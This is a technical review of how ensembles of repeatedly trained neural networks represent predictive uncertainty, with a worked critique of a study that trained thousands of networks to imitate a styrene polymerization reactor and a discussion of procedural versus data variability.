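# Ensembles of repeatedly trained neural networks: representing predictive uncertainty and checking convergence

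## Training randomness, ensembles and predictive uncertainty

A neural network ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately for the same task and used together. Given the same input, the networks return slightly different predictions. The average usually serves as the ensemble's prediction, and the spread serves as a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. Engineers want this measure because a prediction without it can be misleading. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, give the example of a model that predicts a bearing's remaining life as 120 ± 15 weeks. A maintenance planner needs to know the 15-week uncertainty as well as the 120-week estimate.

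Hansen and Salamon showed in 1990 that committees of networks outperform their individual members, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026). Treating disagreement between the networks as uncertainty also assumes that networks which differ only through chance in their training disagree by about as much as one should doubt their predictions. Each network in the ensemble is a member, and the number of members is the ensemble size M. The usual measure of disagreement is the spread, the standard deviation of the members' predictions for one input.

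### What training does

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one layer to the next. Here θ denotes the full list of parameters and f(x; θ) denotes the output for input x. Training searches for a θ that makes the loss small. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the outputs match the known answers in the training data. When the answers are quantities, such as temperatures, the usual loss is the squared difference between output and answer, averaged over the examples.

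Training starts from random weights. For each small batch of examples, the program computes which direction to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. A full pass through the training data is an epoch. A training run is one complete fit, from the starting weights to the final ones, and may last hundreds of epochs. The researcher keeps some examples, called the validation set, out of these updates and uses them to choose settings and decide when to stop.

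Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write the procedure as a single map 𝒯 that acts on the weights over and over:

θ_T = 𝒯 ∘ 𝒯 ∘ … ∘ 𝒯 (θ₀; ξ₁, …, ξ_T)

Here θ₀ is the vector of starting weights, T is the number of steps, and ξ₁, …, ξ_T are the random factors at each step. If the data and all of these are fixed, training produces one particular network. If θ₀ and the ξ's vary, the training procedure defines a probability distribution over trained networks, and each run is one draw from it. An ensemble of repeated runs is therefore a sample from that distribution, whatever else it is meant to represent.

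### Where chance comes in

The starting weights are deliberately random. A common scheme draws each one from a bell curve centred on zero, with a width that depends on how many connections feed into the layer. Programs also reshuffle the training examples before each epoch, as *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains, to remove the effect of any one data order. Some methods add more randomness, such as dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal outputs to zero during training. A seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, fixes all these draws, so two runs with the same seed should be identical.

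Training runs that use the same random seed often still give different results. Graphics processors (GPUs) may add numbers in an order that changes from run to run, and rounding makes the sum depend very slightly on that order. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with every other source of chance held fixed agreed exactly on an ordinary processor, but on a GPU their weights diverged within 100 steps. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that this effect changed the output of one operation by 0.003%. Setting a seed does not control the effect. It can only be switched off, which made the software library they tested about 15% slower.

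A seed often also determines the split into training and validation examples, but the split needs separate treatment because changing it changes which examples the network learns from. *Overcoming Labelled Data Scarcity for Defect Classification in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2025) treats starting weights and splits as separate sources of variation in a setting with few labelled images. Its most sensitive model had standard deviations in accuracy of up to 11%. It therefore matters whether an ensemble's members shared one split. Members of a seed-only ensemble have identical data and different seeds, whereas each member of a perturbed-data ensemble has a resampled or otherwise altered dataset, so the spread of a perturbed-data ensemble reflects chance in the data as well as in the training procedure.

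The clearest evidence for the separate effect of each source of randomness comes from Summers and Dinneen, who trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times per source, varying that source and fixing the rest. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.23 percentage points for starting weights, 0.25 for data order, 0.22 for the GPU library and 0.26 when all the sources varied together. Individual predictions varied much more than accuracy did. Two networks that both scored about 90% gave different labels to more than a tenth of the test images.

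Different sources of randomness have similar effects because training amplifies small differences. When Summers and Dinneen changed one weight by the smallest amount that the computer's number format allows, the trained networks varied about as much as they did with any other source of randomness. Kwok and colleagues removed all other noise and found that changing a single weight could make otherwise identical runs end in different minima of the loss, but only if the change came early. It is less clear how early it must come. Summers and Dinneen used continuing noise instead of a single change and still found nearly the full variation when the noise began after 50 of 500 epochs.

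Language models behave similarly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order vary, 0.0076 when only the weights vary, and 0.0072 when only the order varies. Each estimate comes from five runs and is accurate only to within about a third, so the ranking of the three means little.

Hardware noise does not always matter this much. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) retrained an image generator many times and scored each version with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real ones. Hardware noise alone typically drove the weights apart by 5–6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of the score was only 0.047, compared with 0.438 when every source varied. Networks with clearly different weights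 can thus score almost the same on one measure, so the amount of variation depends on what is measured. The effects of the sources also overlap. Varying the starting weights, the data order and the random noise in the model's loss separately gave standard deviations of 0.294, 0.221 and 0.336. If these effects were independent, they would combine to about 0.50, more than the 0.438 observed. Fixing one source therefore removes less variation than its separate figure suggests.

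One run is not enough to characterise such a distribution. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, therefore treat a model's performance as a distribution, and repeated each of 186 experiments with 100 seeds, for 18,600 runs in all.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, prior and posterior

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. For example, readings from a sensor with random error stay scattered no matter how many are collected. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data or a better kind of model can reduce it.

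The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. If bearings wear out faster in hot rooms but nobody recorded the temperature, the variation due to heat looks like noise. A model that has temperature as an input can learn that variation. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the division as a modelling convention rather than an intrinsic property of the data.

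Bayesian statistics expresses epistemic uncertainty as a probability distribution over the parameters. The prior p(θ) is that distribution before one takes account of the data D, and the posterior p(θ | D) is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The factor p(D | θ) is the probability of the data D if the parameters θ were correct. A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all parameter values, weighted by the posterior. This calculation is intractable for all but the simplest networks, so much of the appeal of ensembles is that they only require training a network several times. It is a separate question whether the trained networks behave like draws from a posterior.

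### The deep-ensemble recipe

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) made ensembles a standard tool for uncertainty by providing a short recipe. The recipe for predicting a quantity is as follows.

1. Give each network two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which together describe a bell curve of plausible outcomes.
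2. Train it on the negative log-likelihood, ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x), where y is the known answer. Large errors cost less where the predicted variance is large, but the first term makes a needlessly large variance expensive.
3. Train M networks independently on the full dataset, each with its own random starting weights and its own shuffling. The recommended default is M = 5.
4. Treat the M bell curves as a mixture with equal weights.

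The recipe also has an optional step, extra training on slightly altered inputs, which helped on only some datasets. Each member is deliberately trained on the full dataset. Bagging, the older alternative, trains each member on a random resample that contains on average only about 63% of the distinct examples, and it made the results worse.

In many applied ensembles, the networks have no variance output, so each predicts a single number and the spread of these predictions is the only measure of uncertainty. Recently, *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* used ten networks, with seeds 0 to 9, to imitate simulations of a bumper beam, and reported a band of the mean prediction plus or minus two standard deviations. According to *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), an ensemble that minimises squared error measures only epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues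 tested such an ensemble on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, and the spread of its five networks described the uncertainty less well than networks that had learned a variance. This limitation matters less when the networks imitate a simulation that always returns the same output for the same input, because the outputs then contain no noise.

In their 2026 review, Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty estimation in deep learning. They add that the advantage over other methods narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. They also note that an ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and M times as much storage.

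### The total-variance formula

The variance of the mixture in step 4 splits into two parts. Write μₘ and σₘ² for the mean and variance that member m predicts at some input, and μ̄ for the average of the means. Then

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The average of the members' variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means estimates the epistemic part. If three members predict means of 9, 10 and 11, each with variance 4, the average variance is 4. The means average 10, so their variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. The total variance is 4.67, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.16. Without variance outputs, the ensemble would provide only the spread of the means, a standard deviation of 0.82.

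The divisor is M because the formula describes a mixture of these M bell curves. An estimate of the variance over all the runs the recipe could have produced treats the members as a sample and should divide by M − 1 instead. In the example, this gives 1 for the variance of the means and 5 for the total variance. Dividing by M underestimates the variance between runs by 20% on average with five members and by 1% with a hundred, so a report of a small ensemble's spread should state the divisor.

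### Error and coverage

Papers in this field often report the mean absolute error, (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|, or the mean squared error, (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², where yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the true and predicted values for n test cases. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 give a mean absolute error of 2 and a mean squared error of 6. The error of 4 accounts for most of the mean squared error because squaring gives large errors more weight. Squaring also puts the result in squared units, so many papers report the square root.

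Unlike those two measures, coverage tests the uncertainty estimate. It is the share of cases in which an interval contains the value it is meant to contain. The bearing's 120 ± 15 weeks is a 95% interval, 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. If a model gives such intervals for many bearings, about 95 in 100 should fail within their intervals.

The appropriate interval depends on whether it is meant to cover the true mean or a new measurement. In the three-member example, a 95% interval runs from about 5.8 to 14.2 when computed from the total variance, and from 8.4 to 11.6 when computed from the spread alone. The narrower interval leaves out the noise in new measurements, so it would contain only about 58% of them even if the true mean were exactly 10. It might still be a good interval for the mean.

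### Four meanings of "convergence"

People who work with ensembles use the word "converged" for at least four different things. In the most familiar sense, a single training run has converged when its loss has stopped falling. Runs that have converged in this sense can still make different predictions. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers had all finished training, yet pairs of them disagreed on a tenth of the images.

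Convergence in the amount of data means that retraining on a larger dataset no longer noticeably changes the predictions. Differences between runs can also remain after this kind of convergence. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, define procedural uncertainty, which comes from sources such as starting weights and data order, as present even with infinite data.

Ensemble-size convergence means that adding members no longer changes a chosen summary, such as the average prediction or the spread, by more than a stated tolerance. The number of members needed, M, depends on the summary. Extra members improve the estimate of the distribution that the training recipe defines, but they don't change that distribution.

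Closeness to the truth is the sense that matters most to a user, and the other three do not guarantee it. If the right answer in the three-member example is 14, a thousand more members might precisely establish the average as 10.0 and the spread as 0.8, but the prediction would still be off by 4. Jiménez and colleagues show this with artificial data from a curve that, at low values of x, oscillates quickly and has very little noise. Regularisation, a set of techniques that keep a network from fitting noise, made their deep ensemble systematically miss the curve there. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low in that region, while the estimated noise rose because the networks' variance outputs had absorbed the error.

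More data might have fixed the problem in that case, but it would not help when the data come from a faulty instrument or a wrong simulation, because the networks would just reproduce the fault more accurately. Detecting an error that all the members share requires something from outside the ensemble, such as independent measurements or a model that there are other reasons to trust.

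## An example from start to finish: networks trained to imitate a polymerization reactor

In *A Robust Learning Methodology for Uncertainty-Aware Scientific Machine Learning Models*, Costa, Rebello and colleagues (2022) used a trusted model of this kind, a set of equations for a reactor that turns styrene into polystyrene. They trained thousands of networks to imitate the equations, then compared the networks' uncertainty with that of the equations. They call the procedure Monte Carlo training, after Monte Carlo methods, which rely on many random draws.

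They wanted to build a soft sensor, a program that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from measurements that are easy to make. In this reactor, the hard-to-measure quantity is viscosity, which determines the grade of the polymer. They built one soft sensor for viscosity and another for temperature, and each is an ensemble.

The work had five steps: estimating which parameter values in the reactor equations were plausible, simulating the reactor with 10,000 sets of these values, searching for a suitable network architecture, training a network on each simulation, and comparing the networks' uncertainty bands with those of the equations.

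### Estimating the reactor's parameters

The reactor is a tank with a cooling jacket. An initiator breaks up into radicals, and these link the monomer, styrene, into chains. The reaction gives off heat. Differential equations track the temperatures, the concentrations and the growth of the polymer. The one for the monomer concentration [M] is

d[M]/dt = (Q_m M_f − Q_t [M]) / V − k_p [M][P]

Monomer enters the reactor, which has volume V, at flow rate Q_m and concentration M_f. Some of it leaves with the total flow Q_t, and some joins growing chains, whose concentration is [P], at a rate that depends on the rate constant k_p. This constant changes with the temperature T as k_p = A_p exp(−E_p/T), where A_p and E_p are two of the parameters that Costa and colleagues had to estimate.

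They had no measurements from a real reactor, so they simulated them. They changed the four input flows 30 times, held each setting for 150 hours, and added random noise of about a tenth of the output range to imitate measurement error. They chose the settings by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each flow's range into equal slices and draws one value from each. The 30 settings therefore cover each range evenly, from 15% below the flow's normal value to 15% above.

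Nobody could repeat this simulation from the published flow rates. The table gives normal flows of 3,312.4 litres per hour for the solvent, 0.5888 for the monomer and 8.6981 for the coolant. The same three numbers appear in the table of model constants as the volume of the cooling jacket and two feed concentrations. *Machine learning multi-step-ahead modelling with uncertainty assessment* (Costa, Rebello and colleagues, 2024) uses the same reactor and lists flows of 459, 378 and 471.6. The error is probably in the 2022 table rather than the simulation, but a reader can't be sure.

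Costa and colleagues estimated the parameters with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from a posterior by a random walk. At each step, the program proposes a parameter set near the current one, solves the equations with it and checks the fit to the data. It always moves to a set with a higher posterior probability, and moves to a less probable set with a chance equal to the ratio of that set's posterior probability to the current one's. Over a long walk, the share of time spent in each region approaches that region's posterior probability. The team used a variant called delayed rejection adaptive Metropolis (DRAM), which makes a second proposal after a rejection and adapts its steps to the samples already collected.

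The walk covered 18 unknowns: 12 model constants and 6 quantities such as the reactor's volume and feed temperature. The program discarded 5,000 samples at the start, then made 72,672 draws to collect 30,000. This took 76 hours because each step starts from the previous one, so the work can't be split between processors. The Geweke diagnostic, which compares an early stretch of the chain with a late one, showed no sign that the samples were still drifting.

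The researchers searched only within 5% of each parameter's nominal value, and this limit partly determined the result. If the data carried no information about a parameter, its samples would be spread evenly over that range, with a standard deviation of 5/√3 ≈ 2.9%. The reported standard deviations are 2.4% for one constant in the termination reaction and 2.3% for the initiator efficiency, so the data evidently narrowed these parameters very little. With limits of 10%, their posterior would probably have been wider, and the uncertainty that the networks were meant to reproduce might have been larger too.

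Simulated data do have the advantage that the researcher knows the true parameter values. Costa and colleagues did not compare their estimates with these values, but their table makes the comparison possible. Most of the 18 estimates are consistent with the true values, but the feed temperature is an exception. As a fraction of the true value, its mean is 0.999 and its standard deviation is 0.00018, so even allowing for rounding, the estimate is at least 2.7 standard deviations too low. One error of that size among 18 parameters could be due to chance, but the rounded figures are also consistent with an error of eight standard deviations, which chance could not explain.

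### One network for each simulation

The researchers drew 10,000 of the 30,000 parameter sets and simulated the reactor with each, using the same 30 input settings every time. They drew complete sets, which preserves the correlations between parameters. For example, a higher A_p can offset a higher E_p, so a set that mixed values from different draws might fit the data badly. Each simulation produced a trajectory of temperature and viscosity over 4,500 hours.

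The networks predict one time step ahead from recent flow rates and the most recent outputs, a structure called NARX (nonlinear autoregressive with exogenous inputs). To decide how many past values to use, Costa and colleagues measured how sharply the output changed with small changes in the inputs, and added past values until this measure stopped improving much. They chose four past values for the inputs and one for the outputs. The published sizes of both networks imply 18 inputs each, which would fit four values of each of the four flow rates plus the previous temperature and viscosity.

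One-step prediction is easy if the network receives the correct previous output. In a long simulation, the network has to use its own previous prediction instead, so errors can build up. The researchers do not make clear which kind of prediction produced their uncertainty bands. The difference can be large. When Costa and colleagues returned to the reactor in 2024, networks that reused their own predictions for 50 steps had much higher uncertainty than a network that predicted all 50 steps at once.

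The 2022 study chose the network architectures with Hyperband, an algorithm that trains many candidate networks briefly, drops the weakest and gives the others more training. The temperature network has two hidden layers, of 100 and 90 neurons, and 11,081 parameters. The viscosity network has six hidden layers, alternating between 150 and 90 neurons, and 71,011 parameters. The preprint by Costa and colleagues and the journal version both list the layer sizes that Hyperband could choose from, and 150 is not among them. Both also report that training the viscosity network took 6.4 times as much computation as training the temperature network. This matches the ratio of their parameter counts, so it may not be based on measured training times.

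The researchers then kept each architecture fixed and trained it on one trajectory after another, using 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Training was to stop once the loss had not improved for 100 epochs. The reported range of 50 to 300 epochs contradicts this rule, since no run could have met it after 50 epochs.

Costa and colleagues don't state how many networks they trained, but their description implies one per trajectory for each variable, or 20,000 in total. Training took 155 hours on one GPU, which would be about 28 seconds per network. The 72,672 draws took 76 hours, or less than four seconds for each solution of the reactor equations. The networks therefore save time only if they are used a great deal after training, as they would be in a control system. The researchers argue that real-time prediction takes little computation because it only involves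 running the trained networks. But 20,000 networks have about 820 million parameters in total, and running them all at every time step takes much more computation than running one.

### How much data each network needed

Before training the ensemble, the researchers tested how much data they needed. They trained 25 networks on 100 "experiments" and averaged the errors, then repeated this with 200, 300, and so on. For viscosity, the mean absolute error levelled off at about 1,500 experiments and the mean squared error at about 1,750. The temperature network needed more than 2,500, although it was smaller. The researchers used 3,100 for both.

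The paper does not define "experiment", but it may mean a single time point. With one sample per hour, a trajectory would have 4,500 points, and a 70% training share would be 3,150, close to the 3,100 used.

On that reading, the test is good evidence of convergence in the amount of data, meaning that longer trajectories would not have made the networks much more accurate. It does not show whether the ensemble had enough networks, because Costa and colleagues did not track the spread, or any other summary of the ensemble, as they added members. Even so, with around 10,000 members the spread is probably stable.

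### The errors of the trained networks

To check the finished networks, the researchers plotted histograms of their mean absolute error (MAE) and mean squared error (MSE). The histograms were not Gaussian, so they doubted that the mean was a good summary and gave the median along with the extremes and the standard deviation. These are the figures for the test data:

| Error on test data | Minimum | Median | Maximum | Standard deviation |
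|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, MAE (× 10⁻³) | 1.49 | 3.57 | 2.26 | 1.82 |
| Viscosity, MAE (× 10⁻³) | 2.35 | 5.55 | 73.5 | 3.38 |
| Temperature, MSE (× 10⁻⁵) | 0.564 | 2.37 | 105 | 4.37 |
| Viscosity, MSE (× 10⁻⁵) | 1.20 | 5.87 | 1,820 | 45.5 |

The maximum in the top row must be wrong, since it is smaller than the median. The standard deviation of 1.82 in that row confirms that the maximum is at fault, because numbers between 1.49 and 2.26 cannot have a standard deviation above half their range, or 0.39. The most likely cause is an error in the power of ten, because a maximum of 22.6 would fit the other entries. Both the preprint by Costa and colleagues and the journal version contain the incorrect maximum.

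Costa and colleagues concluded from the histograms that the networks had generally converged well enough, but they set no threshold for this. Most networks do seem to have trained well. The worst viscosity network had an MSE about 310 times the median, but such failures were rare. If there were 10,000 viscosity networks, no more than about six can have been as bad as the worst, because more would have raised the standard deviation above the reported value. The researchers treat all the networks as equally probable and do not mention removing any. A few failures would barely change the median prediction, but they could widen a band that extends to the most extreme members.

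Oddly, the networks predicted temperature more accurately on the test data, which they had never seen (median MAE 3.57 × 10⁻³), than on the validation data, which the researchers used during training (5.77 × 10⁻³). Viscosity shows a smaller difference in the same direction. The test stretch of the trajectory may have been easier to predict. Costa and colleagues do not explain how they divided the time points, so it is hard to know how demanding the test was. If the split was random, most test points would have had close neighbours in the training data.

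### Comparing the uncertainty bands

In the last step, the researchers drew an uncertainty band around the predictions of the networks and another around those of the reactor equations. An obvious way to draw a band for an ensemble is to take percentiles of the members' predictions at each moment. Costa and colleagues instead based both bands on a variance V, which they drew from an inverse-gamma distribution with

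α = N/2 and β = 2/SSE

where N is the number of data points and SSE is the sum of the squared errors. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. If the errors are Gaussian and nothing is known about V in advance, 1/V follows a gamma distribution with shape N/2 and scale 2/SSE. V is then close to SSE/N, which is the mean squared error, and its relative standard deviation is about √(2/N). With 3,100 points that is 2.5%.

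V is therefore almost constant. For any one network, it is the mean squared error with a little random variation, and it has the same value throughout the trajectory. The spread between members can be narrow when the reactor is steady and wide just after the flows change, but V cannot vary in this way, so a user would learn little from it about when to distrust the soft sensor.

The researchers do not explain how they combined V with the members' predictions. They probably used the method from the group's earlier paper on a gas purification unit, *Mapping Uncertainties of Soft-Sensors Based on Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (Costa, Rebello and colleagues, 2022). That paper describes adding a draw of the variance to each network's prediction and then taking percentiles. This presumably means a random error with that variance, since a variance is in squared units and cannot be added to a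 prediction. If the reactor study did the same, its bands include the spread between members, but mixed with the average misfit.

The two bands in the reactor study also reflect different kinds of error. SSE for the reactor equations measures the misfit to data with added noise, whereas SSE for the networks measures the misfit to simulated training data that probably contained no noise. The table of errors has no units, but if the outputs run from 0 to 1, as is common, the median errors are about half a percent of the range. Noise of a tenth of the range would have made errors that small impossible. If the training data had no noise, the band around the equations mainly reflects the added noise, and the band around the networks reflects how well the networks fit.

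Costa and colleagues plotted the bands for the whole dataset and concluded from their overlap that the networks and the equations were statistically equal. They reported neither coverage nor how far apart the two sets of predictions were. Wide bands overlap easily, so this is weak evidence of agreement. The low test errors are better evidence that the networks copied the equations closely, but they apply to each network's own trajectory and do not show whether the ensemble has the right spread.

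A more informative comparison was possible with the results they already had. For parameter set k, let f_k be the temperature from the reactor equations at some moment, n_k the prediction of the network trained on that trajectory, and e_k = n_k − f_k the network's error. Across all the parameter sets,

Var(n) = Var(f) + Var(e) + 2 Cov(f, e)

Var(f) is the uncertainty from the reactor's parameters, which the ensemble is supposed to reproduce. The other two terms are what the networks add to or subtract from that uncertainty. If every network were a perfect copy, both terms would be zero, and the spread of the ensemble would equal the spread of the 10,000 simulations. A plot of Var(n) and Var(f) over time would have shown directly how closely the two matched.

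### What the members' differences consist of

Costa and colleagues used a perturbed-data ensemble, with each member trained on a different trajectory. The members presumably also differed in their random starting weights, since the paper does not mention fixing a seed. The researchers describe the ensemble as covering the sources of uncertainty comprehensively, but they did not measure how much of the spread came from the trajectories and how much from randomness in training.

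This would have taken little extra work. Training several networks on the same trajectory would isolate the effect of chance in training. The 25 repeats at each step of the data-size test may have been such a set of networks, if they shared the same data, but the study gives only their average errors, not the spread of their predictions.

The group's gas-purification paper comes closer to testing the effect of training alone. The researchers trained 1,000 networks on a single dataset, randomly varying the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate, so the networks differed in these settings and in anything else that changed between runs. They called the resulting spread between networks aleatoric and the wider band that also included the inverse-gamma variance epistemic, and they attributed more than 75% of the total uncertainty to the latter. In the deep-ensemble recipe, the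 two labels are the other way round.

The use of simulated data limits the reactor study in another way. The researchers generated the "measurements" with the same equations that they then fitted and used to train the networks, so the equations had exactly the right form, which is never quite true for a real reactor. The study can show that an ensemble imitates a set of equations, but not that its bands would contain the temperature of a real tank of styrene. Costa and colleagues name an experimental case as the natural next step. They also acknowledge that the method does not cover classification, and that the computation it requires could rule out online learning, in which a model keeps retraining as new data arrive.

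### What the group did next

In its later papers, the group mostly stopped retraining networks and instead applied MCMC to the weights of a single network. The 2024 study of the same reactor collected 20,000 samples of each network's weights and biases and used 1,000 of them to make predictions. Its networks were also much smaller, with 1,581 parameters in the ordinary feedforward one. Because the data stay fixed during MCMC, the spread of the predictions no longer includes differences between simulated trajectories.

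In a companion paper from the same conference, *Physics-informed neural network uncertainty assessment through Bayesian inference*, Costa, Rebello and colleagues took their bands directly from percentiles. They trained a network to satisfy Burgers' equation, a standard test problem for waves that steepen and spread out. They sampled the network's 3,021 parameters by MCMC, made predictions with 10,000 of the samples and plotted the median with 95% limits. Such a band can vary in width along the solution, and theirs narrowed at later times. The histogram of the loss had two peaks, which the researchers took as a sign that the sampler had found two separate groups of solutions, but they saw no significant effect on the predictions.

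The group has come closest to testing ensemble size in its work on gas lift, which injects gas into an oil well to help raise the oil. Rebello, Jäschke and Nogueira (2023), in *Digital Twin Framework for Optimal and Autonomous Decision-Making in Cyber-Physical Systems*, needed a set of models small enough to run alongside the plant. They reduced the number of models until the prediction uncertainty collapsed, then added a 25% safety margin. This guards against an ensemble too small to be useful, but it is a looser requirement than convergence because an estimate of the spread can be quite inaccurate well before it collapses.

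The most recent work on online learning uses a single surrogate network. In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) kept the Hyperband search and the 70/15/15 data split, but retrained the network whenever the simulated plant drifted too far from a reference value. After a sudden change in the feed gas, 43 new samples were enough to find an operating point that met the specifications again. This approach detects errors and corrects them instead of estimating in advance how wrong the model might be.

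*MCMC Informed Neural Emulators for Uncertainty Quantification in Dynamical Systems* (Haario, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to carry MCMC results into a network. The network receives the physical model's parameters as inputs, and MCMC is used to choose the parameter values for training. One network can then imitate the physical model for any plausible parameter set, and a user gets the spread of predictions by feeding in different sets. For the reactor, this would replace 10,000 networks per variable with one. It would also keep chance in training out of the spread, because every prediction would come from the same trained weights. The network would still have its own error, but that error would no longer look like uncertainty about the reactor.

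## Which uncertainty the spread between runs measures

The reactor networks differed in their simulated trajectories and presumably also in their random starting weights, so their spread mixed two kinds of variation. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) separates the two by treating a trained network as a function of two random variables. One is the dataset D, which would differ if it were collected again. The other, γ, covers all the randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the data order.

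### Procedural and data variability

Write h(D, γ) for a network's prediction at some fixed input, and h̄(D) for its average over all values of γ with the dataset held fixed. This average is what an infinitely large seed-only ensemble would predict. Procedural variability is the difference between h(D, γ) and h̄(D). Data variability is the difference between h̄(D) and the value it would approach with unlimited data. The total variance has one term for each:

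Var[h(D, γ)] = E_D[Var_γ(h | D)] + Var_D[h̄(D)]

The first term is the variance between seeds on one dataset, averaged over datasets. The second is the variance between the datasets' average predictions. Suppose there are only two equally likely datasets and two equally likely seeds. Dataset A gives predictions of 9 and 11, and dataset B gives 13 and 15. The variance between seeds is 1 for each dataset, the dataset averages of 10 and 14 have a variance of 4, and all four predictions together have a variance of 5. An ensemble trained only on dataset A with different seeds therefore has a standard deviation of 1, while the standard deviation across both datasets and seeds is 2.24.

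Huang and colleagues also show what averaging does. The average of m networks trained on the same data has variance

Var_D[h̄(D)] + (1/m) E_D[Var_γ(h | D)]

so a larger ensemble reduces procedural variability and leaves data variability untouched. This has an awkward consequence for anyone who uses the spread as an error bar on the ensemble's average. With 100 seeds on dataset A, the members would still have a spread of 1, but chance in training would typically move their average by only 0.1. The average would still be 2 away from the midpoint of the two datasets' averages. The seed-only spread therefore measures the part of the error that averaging mostly removes, and misses the part that remains.

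*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021), an earlier draft of the 2023 paper, split the variance this way but assumed that the two kinds of variability were uncorrelated. The 2023 paper drops that assumption and warns that the two depend on each other.

It also offers a way to remove procedural variability with one extra network instead of a large ensemble. The method relies on a theory of very wide networks, in which training adds a correction to the network's starting function s, and the correction is linear in the training labels y:

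h(x) = s(x) + k(x) · (y − s(X))

Here s(X) lists the starting outputs at the training inputs, and k(x) lists coefficients that depend on neither the labels nor the random start. A second network that begins with the same weights and trains on labels of zero ends at s(x) − k(x) · s(X), which is the part of the first network's prediction that came from the random start. Subtracting it leaves k(x) · y, the prediction of an infinitely large ensemble whose starting functions average zero. Combining this subtraction with resampling of the data gives confidence intervals from as few as four trained networks. The subtraction is exact only for idealised training in which the starting weights are the only source of randomness.

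### What each kind of ensemble holds fixed

The meaning of the spread depends on what the members have in common:

| Ensemble | Same for all members | Different for each member | What the spread estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-only | The whole dataset | Seed | Procedural variability |
| Bootstrap | The pool of examples | Resample and seed | Both kinds, the data part only approximately |
| Noise-perturbed | The inputs | Added noise and seed | Procedural variability and the effect of measurement noise |
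| Simulated from draws of a reference model | The model's equations | Parameter values and seed | Procedural variability and uncertainty about the parameters |

Bagging produces a bootstrap ensemble by training each network on a resample of the data. Resampling approximates collecting the data again, but no resample can contain a kind of example that the original data lacks. A noise-perturbed ensemble has a narrower scope, because it redraws the measurement errors but keeps the same measurement points. Data simulated from a reference model can cover conditions beyond the original data, as long as the model's equations are right.

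Giving every member of a perturbed-data ensemble the same seed probably does not isolate the effect of the data. Even a tiny change to one weight can have about the same effect as a new seed, and a changed dataset is a far larger disturbance. Separating the variability due to the data from the variability due to the seed requires training with several seeds on each of several datasets, which multiplies the number of runs.

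### How much a seed-only ensemble misses

Jiménez and colleagues trained such a grid of networks. Their artificial problem, in which regularisation made a deep ensemble miss part of a curve, was

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise

with x between 0 and 1 and a noise variance of x⁴. The difficult part lies below about x = 0.4. Above that the curve is simple but noisy, and most of the examples fall there.

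Because they knew the formula, Jiménez and colleagues could draw as many new datasets as they liked. They drew 20 and trained 10 networks with different starting weights on each. They call the predictions of all 200 the reference distribution. Then they trained a deep ensemble of 10 members on a single dataset. Its variance was close to the procedural part of the reference variance and below the total. These are the average variances over the test inputs, along with those of a bootstrap ensemble:

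| Training examples | Reference distribution | Deep ensemble | Bootstrap ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's standard deviation would need to be about 2.4 times as large to match the reference. Resampling the data did not help, although a bootstrap ensemble should in principle capture both kinds of variability.

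Leaving out data variability may not explain the whole gap. Jiménez and colleagues found that procedural variance was larger than data variance at almost every input, so leaving out the data part should usually remove less than half of the total variance. But the averages for 100 examples differ by a factor of almost six. A few inputs with very large data variability could produce this difference. Training length could too, since the reference networks trained for 500 epochs and the settings listed for the deep ensemble are 50, 250 and 500.

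The gap was much smaller with real data. Jiménez and colleagues split 1.2 million records of New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of trip duration. Their figures imply a total variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 is procedural. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the records had a variance of 0.0083, so its standard deviation was about 20% too small. It underestimated the reference variance for about 80% of the test trips according to the text, though a figure caption implies 70%.

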